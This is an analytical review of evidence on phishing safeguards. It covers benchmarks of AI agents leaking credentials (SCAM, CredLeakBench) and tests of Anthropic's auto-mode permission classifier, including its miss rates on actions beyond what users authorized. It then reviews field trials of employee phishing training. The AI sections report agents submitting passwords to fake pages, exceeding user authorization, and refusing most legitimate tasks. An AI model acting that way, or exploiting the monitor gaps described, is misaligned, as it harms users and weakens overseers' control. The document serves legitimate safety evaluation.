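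SCAM is closer to real use than a quiz, on which a model would get credit for recognizing phishing even if it failed to act on that knowledge. Meller cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 identified phishing websites almost perfectly when asked. But in one SCAM scenario, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the test, typed the user's password into a fake login page and only then explained that the address looked like phishing.

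Each of eight models ran all 30 scenarios three times with no special instructions and three times with a 1,200-word text of security advice, for a total of 720 attempts under each condition. With the advice, critical failures fell from 287 to 10, or from 40% of attempts to 1.4% if an attempt can contain at most one failure. All eight models improved, and the weakest improved the most. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average safety score rose from 34.9% to 94.8%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 92.4% to 98.3%.

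The introduction to the same post gives different numbers, with six models tested and critical failures dropping from 65 to 2. Meller doesn't explain the difference, but the smaller figures probably come from a single run of six models, perhaps in an earlier round of testing. Six models with 30 scenarios each would make 180 attempts, so the failure rate would have dropped from 36% to 1.1%, close to the drop from 40% to 1.4% in the full results. The relative reduction is about 97% either way, so the discrepancy matters little, though only the drop from 287 to 10 matches the design Meller describes.

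The design comes close to measuring both H₀ and H₁, because the same model handles the same email with and without the text. Running each scenario three times also helped, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had anywhere from 6 to 11 critical failures in a run without the text. A single run under each condition could therefore have shown a large improvement by chance. 1Password released the scenarios, scoring system and text under an open license, so anyone can repeat the test or change it.

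It is harder to tell how well the result applies to traps outside the test, because 1Password wrote both the test and the treatment. Meller says the text doesn't mention any of the scenarios, but some of its rules fit them closely. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to forward meeting notes that have passwords buried in them. Without the text, every model forwarded the notes in every run. The text tells agents to read content before sharing it, and Meller credits this rule with solving the scenario. If 1Password's staff knew about this failure when they wrote the rule, the result shows that instructions can fix a known problem. Meller also says the approach generalizes to threats an agent hasn't seen. Testing that would take new scenarios, preferably written by someone outside 1Password after the text was final.

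The 720 attempts also covered only 30 scenarios. GPT-4.1 Mini failed the same scenarios in the same way each time, so 1Password learned very little from the reruns about how the model would handle other scenarios. Four models had no critical failures in any run with the text. But a model that fails on 10% of traps would still have a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of getting through 30 randomly chosen ones without failing, so a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%, and these 30 weren't a random sample. Meller acknowledges that the scenarios can't represent every threat, that the test leaves out real browsers and attacks that develop over long conversations, and that the results are preliminary.

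1Password's test also doesn't show which part of the text matters, because it compared the text with no instructions at all. A single sentence telling the agent to watch for scams might have achieved much of the same improvement. The 2007 phishing study used a more demanding comparison, between embedded training and another form of teaching.

### Leaks and refusals

SCAM's published results do not include a false-alarm rate, which is their most important omission. Under the scoring Meller describes, an agent could do very well by treating every message as a scam.

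In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) measured both leaks and false alarms. They gave agents passwords and personal data for 15 invented online services, such as banks and shops. Each phishing scenario is paired with a legitimate one that has the same service, style of request and security instructions, but a genuine address. The user either gives the agent a link and asks it to log in, or only asks it to sort through an inbox. The benchmark counts a leak when the agent submits the data to the wrong place, whatever it says afterwards.

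The seven models leaked data in 20% to 77% of phishing cases when users asked them to log in. Ahmed and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce this rate. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points.

| Change to the instructions | Setting | Model | Leaks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User words the request cautiously | Login request | GPT-5-mini | −50.5 | −46.9 |
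| Agent gets the official addresses and must check them | Login request | GPT-5-mini | −49.5 | +23.4 |
| Agent may release data only to trusted sites | Inbox | GPT-5.6-luna | −31.3 | +46.9 |
| Agent may release data only to trusted sites | Inbox | Gemini 3.6 Flash | −10.5 | −56.3 |

The first two changes, cautious wording and supplying the official addresses, reduced GPT-5-mini's leaks by almost the same amount, so a benchmark with only phishing cases would have rated them about equal. But cautious wording made the agent far less useful, while having the addresses made it more useful. Supplying the addresses reduced leaks and increased completed tasks for five of the seven models, though a company using this approach would have to provide the correct addresses and keep them up to date. The last two rows show that the same policy can help one model on both measures and badly impair another.

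SCAM's text could resemble either of the first two rows. Its materials are open, so someone could find out which by adding a matching legitimate version of each scenario and running each pair with and without the text.

Even when a test includes legitimate cases, someone still has to decide what the right answer is in each. Ahmed and colleagues count a false refusal whenever the agent submits no form in a legitimate case. That is reasonable if the user has asked it to log in, but less so if the user only wanted an inbox sorted. In the inbox setting, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 1.8% of phishing cases and had a false-refusal rate of 88.3%, though many users would not want it to log in to their bank without being asked.

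Leak rates also depend on what counts as a leak. Ahmed and colleagues include cases in which the agent sends data to the correct address over an unencrypted connection. This is unsafe, but a reader might not think of it as phishing. When users asked it to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 31.2% of phishing cases overall and in 90.6% of the unencrypted ones. The unencrypted cases are one of eight equally common types, so without them its leak rate would be about 23%.

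### Anthropic's tests of auto mode

According to Anthropic, Claude Code in auto mode first decides whether an action the agent proposes needs checking. It lets actions that can't change anything, and some routine work, run unchecked, and sends the rest to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain injected instructions. A separate filter checks those pages and files for prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any.

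The classifier has two stages. The first is a quick filter that gives only a yes-or-no verdict and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step over the same information and makes the final decision. When an action is denied, the agent gets a reason so that it can look for a safer way to do the task. A person has to step in after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

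The second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch anything that the first stage missed. If it clears a dangerous action that the first stage flagged, it adds a miss. Anthropic's tests from March 2026 show both effects.

| Test set | Number of actions | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
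| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage alone would have blocked about 850, and adding the second stage reduced this to about 40. That reduction is probably enough to keep people who use Claude Code all day from switching the tool off. But adding the second stage also made the miss rate two to three times as high as with the first stage alone.

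Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 17% miss rate, which it calls "the honest number", but the figure is imprecise because it corresponds to 9 misses in only 52 dangerous actions. The 95% Wilson interval for that result runs from about 9% to 30%. The range for the invented cases is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, because there are 1,000 of them. The 6.6% reported for the first stage doesn't match a whole number of misses in 52, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

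This range accounts only for random variation, and there are two other reasons to treat the 17% with care. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on those, because an action that looks innocent to a person may also look innocent to an AI model. Anthropic also used the 52 cases to develop the classifier. It adjusted the first stage to catch more of them, and it compared designs partly by how well they did on them. A system usually does better on the cases its developers used to tune it than on new ones. 1Password's text has the same problem, and the remedy for both is to test on new cases that weren't used in development.

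The miss rate also depends heavily on the choice of cases. The same classifier missed 17% of the real actions and 5.7% of the invented ones, and the likely ranges for the two rates don't overlap. The invented cases involve sending private data to places it shouldn't go, which is usually wrong whatever the user has asked for. In the real cases, the right answer often depended on what the user had agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

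Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission prompts, but arguably worse for those who review each action carefully. The March tests included no human reviewers, so they can't show how many users review actions that carefully.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

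In April 2026, an outside team (Ji, Li and colleagues, *Measuring the Permission Gate*) reported a miss rate of 81% for auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on computer systems, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open exactly what the agent may touch, how much it may affect or how risky the work is. They gave the requests to Claude Code and examined the 253 resulting actions that changed something. The 95% range for the miss rate was 73.8% to 87.4%, far above the range for Anthropic's 17%. The team attributes the gap to a different workload and says that the two results don't contradict each other.

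Part of the gap comes from differences in what the figures cover. The classifier never evaluated 93 of the 253 actions because auto mode allows those kinds of action without checking. BestHub's summary of the research, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gives the counts needed to separate these actions from those the classifier evaluated.

| | Dangerous: blocked | Dangerous: allowed | Harmless: blocked | Harmless: allowed |
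|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier evaluated (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Actions it did not evaluate (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The 81% is 115 of 142 dangerous actions, including those the classifier never evaluated. Of the 91 it did evaluate, it missed 64, or 70%. Someone who wants to improve the classifier needs the 70% figure. A company deciding whether to rely on auto mode should care more about the 81%, since an unchecked action can do as much damage as one the classifier wrongly approved. Unchecked actions account for only 11 points of the 64-point gap.

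The labels may account for more. In Anthropic's set of real cases, an action counted as dangerous because an employee had refused it or someone had flagged it later. According to BestHub, Ji and colleagues used the AI model Claude Opus as a judge, and people checked its verdicts. Deciding whether an ambiguous request authorizes an action is hard, and some of these labels are surely debatable. But a moderate number of errors wouldn't change the miss rate much. If half of the 115 misses were really harmless actions, it would still be 68%.

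Many of the classifier's apparent errors could come from a more basic disagreement about what users had authorized. The classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous actions it evaluated and 32% of the harmless ones, so on these requests it did no better than blocking about three actions in ten at random. Making it stricter or more lenient wouldn't solve this, because both rates would rise or fall together. The classifier may be unable to judge such cases, but the same pattern would appear if the classifier and the labels used different standards for what counts as permission. To tell these explanations apart, several people could label each action without seeing the classifier's decision, and the researchers could report how often the labelers agreed. If the labelers often disagreed, a high miss rate would be weaker evidence against the classifier.

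The choice of scenarios is probably the main reason the two results differ. Ji and colleagues deliberately made every request ambiguous, and most of the misses in Anthropic's own tests involved ambiguity about what the user had agreed to. Both results could therefore be accurate for the same classifier. Suppose it misses 70% of dangerous actions that follow ambiguous requests and 5% of the others. If 18% of dangerous actions follow ambiguous requests, it misses 17% overall. If half do, it misses 38%. Another company's miss rate depends on how clearly its own staff write their requests, so neither published figure gives the rate it should expect.

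## The UC San Diego Health trial

A company can run a randomized trial to measure how well a safeguard works on its own staff. The trial that Ho and colleagues analyzed at UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system, is a useful model for testing AI oversight because the employer hardly changed its normal routine and could still separate the effect of the phishing training from everything else that happened that year.

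### How the trial worked

The trial ran from January to October 2023 and covered 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. In each of eight months, the employer sent every employee one simulated phishing email. It used ten different emails in all.

The employer randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people for the whole period. Members of the control group who clicked a simulated phishing link saw an ordinary error page that didn't mention phishing. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw a lesson, either a static page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions. Each type had a generic version from Proofpoint's library and a contextual version built around the email the employee had just fallen for.

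The employer also randomly split each group into four tracks, which received the emails in different orders. As a result, a quarter of the control group and a quarter of each trained group received the same email in any month.

This design avoids most of the problems with a before-and-after series, because easy emails, holiday weeks, staff turnover and regression to the mean affect the control group too. The four orders help in case what people learn depends on which email they see first. The groups had equal failure rates in the first month, before anyone had seen a lesson, as expected if random assignment worked.

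The design can't rule out that trained employees learned to recognize the tests, since the lesson reveals that the email was a simulation and the control group's error page does not. If they did, the trial overstates their protection against real attacks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could also understate the benefit of training, because seeing an error page after an odd email may have made some people in the control group more careful.

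The employer was already running phishing tests, so for the experiment it only had to withhold the lessons from a fifth of its staff.

### A small effect

The table gives each group's failure rate, averaged over the ten emails, and how employees used the lessons.

| Group | Average failure rate | Lessons completed | Median time on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.8% | – | – |
| Generic static | 12.2% | 32.6% | 7 seconds |
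| Generic interactive | 11.9% | 15.6% | 0 seconds |
| Contextual static | 12.0% | 24.2% | 10 seconds |
| Contextual interactive | 12.1% | 23.5% | 6 seconds |

Together, the trained groups averaged 12.0%, which is 1.7 percentage points below the control group before rounding. That is one fewer click for every 58 emails.

Ho and colleagues also used a statistical model to compare trained and untrained employees' results from the second month onward, holding constant the email, the month, the order of the emails and the employee's number of earlier failures. Training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5% (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950).

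The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The control group's average failure rate of 13.76% gives odds of 0.1376 / 0.8624, or 0.1596. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.905 gives 0.1444, which corresponds to a failure rate of 12.62%, a relative fall of 8.3%. Ho and colleagues write that trained users were "9.5% less likely" to fail, which treats the odds ratio as a risk ratio (the ratio of two probabilities). The difference is small here but grows as the event becomes more common. Starting from a failure rate of 50%, the same odds ratio would give 47.5%, a relative fall of only 5%.

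This conversion turns the model's estimate into a fall of about 1.1 points, less than the 1.7 in the raw averages. The model's adjustment for earlier failures is one likely reason for the difference. If a lesson in March stops someone from clicking in April, that person enters May with fewer recorded failures. Comparing employees with equal records then hides part of the training's effect. The conversion is also approximate, because the model's odds ratio describes the change for an individual employee, not for the whole workforce.

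UC San Diego's press release, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, states that training reduced the likelihood of clicking by 2%. A reader would take this to mean a fall from 13.8% to 13.5%. The writer seems to have rounded the 1.7-percentage-point reduction up to 2 and treated it as a relative reduction, which makes the training look several times less effective than it was.

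### Statistical and practical significance

The effect is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001. If training did nothing, fewer than one in a thousand trials like this would show a difference at least as large. But the employer sent almost 148,000 emails, and with that much data even a very small effect can be statistically significant. The conference reviewers who summarized the paper wrote that training had "no significant effect", which is wrong in the statistical sense. They may have meant that the effect was too small to matter.

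Converted the same way as before, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.6 points to one of about 1.7 points, so even the more favorable end is small.

Whether a fall of this size is worth paying for depends on how many attacks reach the staff. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. It estimates that a filter with a 99.9% success rate would still let through about 15,000 potentially malicious emails. At the trial's average rates, employees would click on these about 2,060 times a month without training and 1,810 times with it. Preventing 250 clicks may have some value, particularly if each one could cost the employer money, but it would barely hinder an attacker who needs only one.

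Attackers can also choose the lure. With the most effective email in the trial, about a changed vacation policy, the control group failed 31.0% of the time and the trained groups 30.8%. An attacker who had found this lure would have had almost the same success against trained staff as against untrained staff. The training helped more with some other emails, such as a fake building evacuation plan, where the control group failed 11.7% of the time and the trained groups 8.6%.

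Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once, 26% at least twice, and one person clicked every time. The press release describes more employees falling for the emails "as time went on", but the 56% is a running total, which can't go down. If everyone had a constant 10% chance of clicking each month, 57% would have clicked at least once by the eighth month. A patient attacker can therefore eventually fool most of the staff, even if the staff don't get worse at spotting phishing.

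### Why the lessons did so little

Employees received a lesson only when they failed a test, so the trained groups' 15,332 failures over the eight months led to about one lesson per employee. Employees completed 24% of these lessons, measured by whether they pressed a button at the end. The average employee in a trained group therefore completed about a quarter of one lesson.

Depending on the type of lesson, 37% to 51% of training sessions were recorded as lasting zero seconds. Browser software that blocks the timer may explain some of these, but many people evidently closed the page at once. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that people treat security as secondary to their work than that they were tired of the training. Employees completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so repetition doesn't seem to have put them off.

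The main result includes everyone assigned to training, even those who never saw a lesson or closed it immediately. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of running the program, which is what an employer pays for, but usually understates a lesson's effect on someone who receives it. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose steadily from about 10% to 56%, so on average perhaps 30% of the trained employees had already been shown a lesson when a new test arrived. If the whole 1.7-point difference came from them, their failure rate must have fallen by about 6 points, which would be a respectable effect.

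The content of the lessons may explain little of the benefit, however. Employees completed the generic static lessons at twice the rate of the generic interactive ones, yet all four trained groups had failure rates within 0.3 points of each other. Perhaps employees benefited mostly from finding out that they had been caught, which takes a second or two. Ho and colleagues also suspect that people mainly learned that phishing exists and what the lure they fell for looked like.

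If so, an employer could make its tests more useful by explaining them to everyone. The University of South Florida (2025) reports that employees in another study learned better when a follow-up message went to the whole staff, including those who had not been fooled.

### People who finished a lesson

Ho and colleagues also looked for a larger benefit among people who completed the training. In the interactive groups, employees who had finished at least one lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who had received lessons without finishing any (odds ratio 0.809, interval 0.730 to 0.896). In the static groups, finishing at least one lesson made no clear difference, but each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing (odds ratio 1.185, interval 1.110 to 1.266). Elsewhere in the paper, they give this increase as 15%.

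These comparisons are not randomized, because employees chose whether to finish the lesson they were randomly assigned. Careful people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to avoid phishing. This selection effect would make the lesson look effective even if it taught nothing.

Ho and colleagues argue that selection can't be the whole explanation. If careful people finish lessons and also click less, people who finish static lessons should do better too, and they did not. They also argue that static lessons themselves may cause the apparent harm. Only someone who fails repeatedly can complete several lessons, so repeat completers might just be easier to fool, but the interactive groups did not show the same pattern. They leave the question open, and accept that the few people who finished interactive lessons may have been unusually willing to learn about security.

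They assume that finishing a lesson selects for the same kind of person in both formats, which seems doubtful. To complete a static lesson, employees only had to scroll to the bottom of the page and press a button. In the interactive version, the button appeared only after they had answered every question. People who finished the interactive version were therefore probably more careful, while some who finished the static version may have pressed the button just to get rid of the page. Selection could then produce an apparent benefit in one format and none in the other.

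The randomized comparison doesn't settle whether finishing an interactive lesson helps. The static groups averaged 12.1% and the interactive groups 12.0%, and both did better than the control group, so neither format did harm overall. But so few people finished the interactive lessons that a real 19% reduction among them would have changed the group average by only a fraction of a point. A stronger test would require a random subset of the people who click to finish the lesson before they can close it.

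### The annual course

All employees also had to take an online security course from KnowBe4 once a year. Ho and colleagues checked whether people who had taken it recently did better on the simulated emails. They found no clear relationship. The odds ratio for failing was 0.998 for each additional 30 days since the course (interval 0.996 to 1.000), so someone who took the course 12 months ago had about 2% lower odds of failing than someone who had just finished it. If the course had a benefit that faded, the odds should have risen over that time.

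This result is weaker than the one on embedded lessons because nobody randomly assigned the course. When employees took it depended on when they joined and how promptly they completed it, and on average 16% were overdue. The course was also compulsory, so there was no untrained group. Recent and earlier participants would look the same whether the course did nothing or gave everyone a benefit that lasted for years. Ho and colleagues consider a lasting benefit unlikely because earlier studies found that people forget such training within months. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't justify their claim to have "shown" that annual training does not protect the organization. Dameff and Mirian (2025), two of the researchers, more accurately wrote in their conference talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, that the training had "no observable benefit".

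Beauceron Security, a training company, has published figures that seem to show the opposite. Its paper *Why Bad Awareness Training Fails* cites an independent researcher's analysis of more than 500 organizations, in which the probability of clicking on a phishing email rises from 3.5% immediately after training to over 15% after 90 days and 95% after 360 days. But only 31% of the untrained staff at UC San Diego Health clicked on even the vacation email, so 95% can hardly be the chance of clicking on a single email. It is probably the chance of having clicked at least once since the training. That chance rises over time even if people forget nothing, so the figures wouldn't show that the training wears off.

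### Limits of the data

The trial took place at one employer, though Rozema and Davis also found training ineffective at a financial technology firm. The embedded lessons came from one vendor, whose contract barred the researchers from publishing them. The trial also measured clicks, not stolen passwords or breaches. At the university studied in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, employees clicked on 12.5% of simulated emails but submitted their login details in only 3.0% of cases where the test recorded submissions.

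Ho and colleagues excluded anyone who was not an active full-time employee, had never been assigned the annual course, or never logged in to the email system during the study. These exclusions are unlikely to bias the comparison between groups, because seeing a phishing lesson should not affect whether someone met any of these criteria.

The months lost to the quarantine error are more awkward, because both losses were in the control group. They may explain an oddity in the published counts. Of the 11,077 employees who clicked at least once, 9,049 were in the trained groups, which leaves 2,028 in the control group. Given the approximate group sizes, that is 57% of trained employees and 51% of untrained ones, which makes the training look harmful. But the quarantine error removed data for a quarter of the control group in each of two consecutive months, possibly the same people both times.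 The control group therefore had fewer recorded chances to fail, and if the missing emails were effective ones, this could account for much of the gap. Comparing failure rates email by email, as the 1.7-point figure does, largely avoids the problem. Outsiders can't check this explanation because the employer's policies prevent the researchers from sharing the raw data, though they did publish their analysis code.

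### Replies from defenders of training

Roger Grimes of KnowBe4 responded to the study in SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, acknowledging a bias as an employee of a training company. He objects that such studies never run training the way KnowBe4 recommends, with tests at least once a month. But UC San Diego Health did test monthly. Its contextual lessons also showed people immediately what they had missed, as Grimes and Kraemer recommend in *Data Confirms Value of Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing*. The trial didn't include the short monthly lesson for everyone that KnowBe4 also recommends, so a fuller program might work better.

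The evidence for frequent phishing tests comes from KnowBe4's customers. Grimes and Kraemer report that failure rates fell most among users who were tested at least weekly. But those users failed 9.0% of their first tests, compared with 13.9% for users whose employers tested them least often, so the groups differed from the start.

Grimes also compares breaches, which are closer to the harm that matters. Grimes writes that four in ten companies have a breach each year, while fewer than 3% of KnowBe4's customers have had one since becoming customers. Training can't explain a gap this large. Grimes attributes 70% to 90% of breaches to social engineering, so even if training prevented all of those, at least 4% of companies would still have a breach each year. That is more than KnowBe4 reports for its customers' whole time with the company. The two figures probably count different things or describe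 very different companies.

Other defenders argue that the trial tested bad training. On Hoxhunt's podcast *Does Security Awareness Training Even Work?*, the security specialist David Badanes calls the study "an indictment of bad programs" and objects to selection bias, confounding variables and a short time horizon. Selection bias and confounding are concerns for the results on the annual course and on people who finished lessons, but random assignment addresses both in the main comparison. Eight months is fairly short, though KnowBe4 reports that failure rates fall by about 40% within 90 days.

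The complaint about quality is stronger, since the lessons may well have been poor. Christian Dameff, one of the researchers, told a conference audience that the results don't mean training can never work, according to SC Media's *Black Hat*. Steven Furnell, a member of the engineering association IEEE, told IEEE Transmitter (2025) that success depends on the form of the training and the support that goes with it. But the trial used standard lessons from a major vendor, along with versions tailored to each email. Showing that a different program works better would require testing it against a control group. Beauceron Security says that people who complete its follow-up course click 40% less than those who don't, but this comparison has the same selection problem as the 19% figure for interactive lessons.

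One defense of training is that it gets people to report phishing sooner. The security company Sophos runs simulations mainly for this purpose, according to McKerchar in *Phake phishing*. The trial can't show whether training has this effect. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, because employees at UC San Diego Health had several ways to report phishing.

Scott Currie, the hospital system's security chief, helped with the study and has kept the simulations. He told HealthTech that even a "marginal or negligible" effect has some value because the tests keep staff talking about security. He is also holding more live sessions tailored to particular departments, which he considers by far the most effective way to get people to understand the risks. He may be right, but the trial didn't include such sessions. If he scheduled the departments in random order, those still waiting for a session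 could serve as a control group.

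## Other field trials and why they disagree

Other employers have tested phishing training on their own staff, and their results differ from UC San Diego Health's. In one trial, trained employees failed phishing tests more often than untrained ones. In another, a short message after a failure cut repeat failures from 50% to 40%. Two more trials found no clear effect. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared the training with, how soon they tested people again and how many employees they left untrained.

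### Training against nothing

The most discouraging result comes from *Phishing in Organizations*. A large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT sent eight simulated phishing emails to 14,733 randomly chosen employees over 15 months. If employees in one half of the group did something dangerous, such as entering a password, they landed on a page that explained the test and offered a video and quizzes, which they were free to close. The other half saw no such page.

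Employees assigned to training clicked 3,593 times and the others 3,087 times. Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the failure rates were 6.1% and 5.2%. The gap was wider for dangerous actions. The training half took 2,730 of them, 27% more than the other half's 2,155. Each person received the emails in random order, so easy or hard lures can't explain the difference.

The researchers suggest that the training page gave people a false sense of security. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and got 151 complete responses. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Someone who believes that has less reason to be careful. But few people replied, and nobody tested whether those who felt safe later clicked more, so the explanation is plausible at best.

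Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing feedback*, found the opposite. They sent two simulated emails, two weeks apart, to about 11,000 employees of a Florida health company and randomly chose who would get feedback after the first. Employees in the feedback group who fell for the first email immediately saw a page telling them so, with a few tips. Of these, 40% fell for the second email, compared with 50% of those who had fallen for the first and got no feedback. Employees in the feedback group who ignored the first email got a message a week later that congratulated them and asked them to report suspicious emails. Of these, 20% fell for the second email, compared with 22% of those who had ignored the first and got no message.

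The 10-point fall is not directly comparable with the 1.7 points that Ho and colleagues found at UC San Diego Health, because the two figures describe different groups of people. Only about 9% of Bender and colleagues' participants fell for the first email, so a 10-point fall among them lowers the failure rate of the whole workforce by about 0.9 points. About 80% ignored the first email, and a 2-point fall among them lowers the overall rate by another 1.6 points. These estimates are rough because the published rates are rounded, but the ordinary email sent a week later probably prevented more failures than the page shown at the moment of the mistake. At UC San Diego Health, the 1.7 points would mean a fall of about 6 points among people who had already been shown a lesson, which is not so far from 10.

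A third trial also favors training. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) tested information about phishing, the experience of a simulated attack, and the two together on more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry. Information and experience each substantially reduced the share of employees who gave away their password, an outcome closer to real harm than a click. Giving employees both worked no better than giving them one.

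### Training against a reminder

An employee who lands on a training page learns that they have just been fooled and gets advice on how to avoid it next time. A trial that compares the page with no page measures the combined effect of both. To find out whether the advice helps, researchers have to tell the comparison group that they were fooled but not give them the advice.

Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, compared training with a simple notice among 1,359 employees of an organization in Washington, DC. They sent three phishing emails, in February, May and September 2011. Employees in the control group who clicked saw a four-sentence notice that they had fallen for a phishing email. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page that marked the email's suspicious features in color, worded differently for each group. Among people who had clicked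 on the first email, 34% of those who got training clicked on the second, compared with 36% of those who got the notice. The wording of the training made no clear difference either.

Many employees probably never read the advice. In the last round, the median time on the page was between 27 and 38 seconds, depending on the wording. The researchers estimated that reading all of it took more than a minute. Some people thought the page was part of the attack and closed it at once.

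The control group in Caputo and colleagues' trial was told when they had been phished. Bender and colleagues describe that group as receiving no feedback, which would make the two trials contradict each other. Bender and colleagues compared telling people they had been phished and giving them advice with giving no feedback, while Caputo and colleagues tested what the advice adds to being told. Both results make sense if being told accounts for most of the effect.

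Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, made both comparisons in one trial. They sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company over about six weeks. The table shows how many of the employees who entered login details on a fake site did so again.

| What happened after a failure | Employees | Failed again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 31% |
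| Training page at once | 151 | 22% |
| Warning email the next morning | 136 | 15% |
| Training page at once and warning email | 143 | 14% |
| Training page the next day | 146 | 14% |

The warning email, which the researchers call a deterrent, told employees that another failure would mean mandatory training, and it also went to their managers. It worked at least as well as the training page, and adding the page made almost no difference. Lain and colleagues also interviewed 25 participants, most of whom had failed at least twice. Almost all of those who remembered the training page said they had not read it, mostly because they lacked time or had already realized it was a test. The few who had read it said they already knew the advice. Participants valued the occasional reminder to be careful.

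Lain and colleagues conclude that the reminder explains the benefit of training. That may be right, but they never tested a reminder alone, because the warning email also contained a threat and involved the manager. Threats can have large effects. Bender and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Kim, Lee and Kim at a manufacturing company, which used punishments few employers would want to copy. Employees who fell for a test got a visit from the security team, temporarily lost access to the internal network and had to explain themselves in writing. Their failure rate on the next test was 25 percentage points lower than that of employees who escaped punishment.

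Some kinds of training content may still help. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* summarizes a 2017 field experiment with 355 students and staff at a university. Ten days after training, people who had learned mindfulness techniques were less likely to fall for a simulated phishing email than people who had learned rules for spotting phishing or people with no training. This fits the Swiss interviews, in which people who failed repeatedly could name the signs of phishing but were not thinking about them while clearing their inbox.

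### What a null result can rule out

Rozema and Davis ran the largest trial that found no statistically significant effect. They randomly assigned employees at a financial technology firm to a video course with a quiz, the same course plus interactive exercises, or no training until after the test. Each employee received one simulated phishing email within three months. The failure rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% among untrained ones. Rozema and Davis say this confirms that training is ineffective.

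The trial had 12,511 participants, but only 462 were in the control group, because the firm had to give most employees their annual training for compliance reasons. The control group's size largely determines how small an effect the trial could find. If both groups have a failure rate of about 10%, the standard error of the difference between them (its typical random variation) is

√(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/462 + 1/12,049)) = 0.0142, or 1.4 percentage points.

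The trial had an 80% chance of finding a significant result only if the true difference was at least 4.0 points, or about 2.8 standard errors. If training at this firm had cut failures by 1.7 points, as it did at UC San Diego Health, the trial would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting the effect. Increasing the number of trained employees, even to a million, would have lowered the detectable difference only to 3.9 points. Splitting the same 12,511 people into two equal groups would have lowered it to 1.5 points.

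"No significant effect" therefore means only that the data are compatible with zero, and they may be compatible with many other values too. The 95% interval for Rozema and Davis's result runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 3.5, which includes both the small benefit at UC San Diego Health and the small harm in *Phishing in Organizations*. Still, an employer that would pay for training only if it cut a 10% failure rate in half can be fairly confident that this training did not.

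A much smaller trial shows the problem more starkly. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, 2026) tested a short message meant to make staff at a large Norwegian hospital uncomfortable about the gap between what they believe about security and what they do. The researchers randomly assigned about 830 staff to a security questionnaire with or without the message, then sent everyone a simulated phishing email. Few people answered the questionnaire, so the comparison came down to 32 people who saw the message, of whom 44% clicked, and 34 who did not, of whom 65% clicked.

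A 21-point fall, if real, would be one of the largest effects in this field. Yeng and colleagues report a p-value of 0.22 and say that their evidence doesn't establish a reliable effect. Their test also included 753 people who had not answered the questionnaire and so were not part of the randomized comparison. Testing only the two randomized groups gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is still not significant. The control group had also just answered dozens of questions about security, so the trial compared one security reminder with another.

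The table covers four of these comparisons. A negative difference means fewer failures in the group named first. The last column gives the size of the true difference that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Comparison | People in the smaller group | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozema and Davis: training or none | 462 | +0.7 | −2.1 to +3.5 | 4 |
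| Caputo and colleagues: training page or notice | 173 | −2.5 | −10.6 to +5.5 | 11 |
| Lain and colleagues: warning email or training page | 136 | −6.4 | −15.4 to +2.6 | 13 |
| Yeng and colleagues: message or none | 32 | −21 | −45 to +3 | 34 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant, but only the first comparison rules out a large benefit. Caputo and colleagues' result is compatible with a training page preventing 10 more failures per 100 people than a notice does, and with it having no extra benefit.

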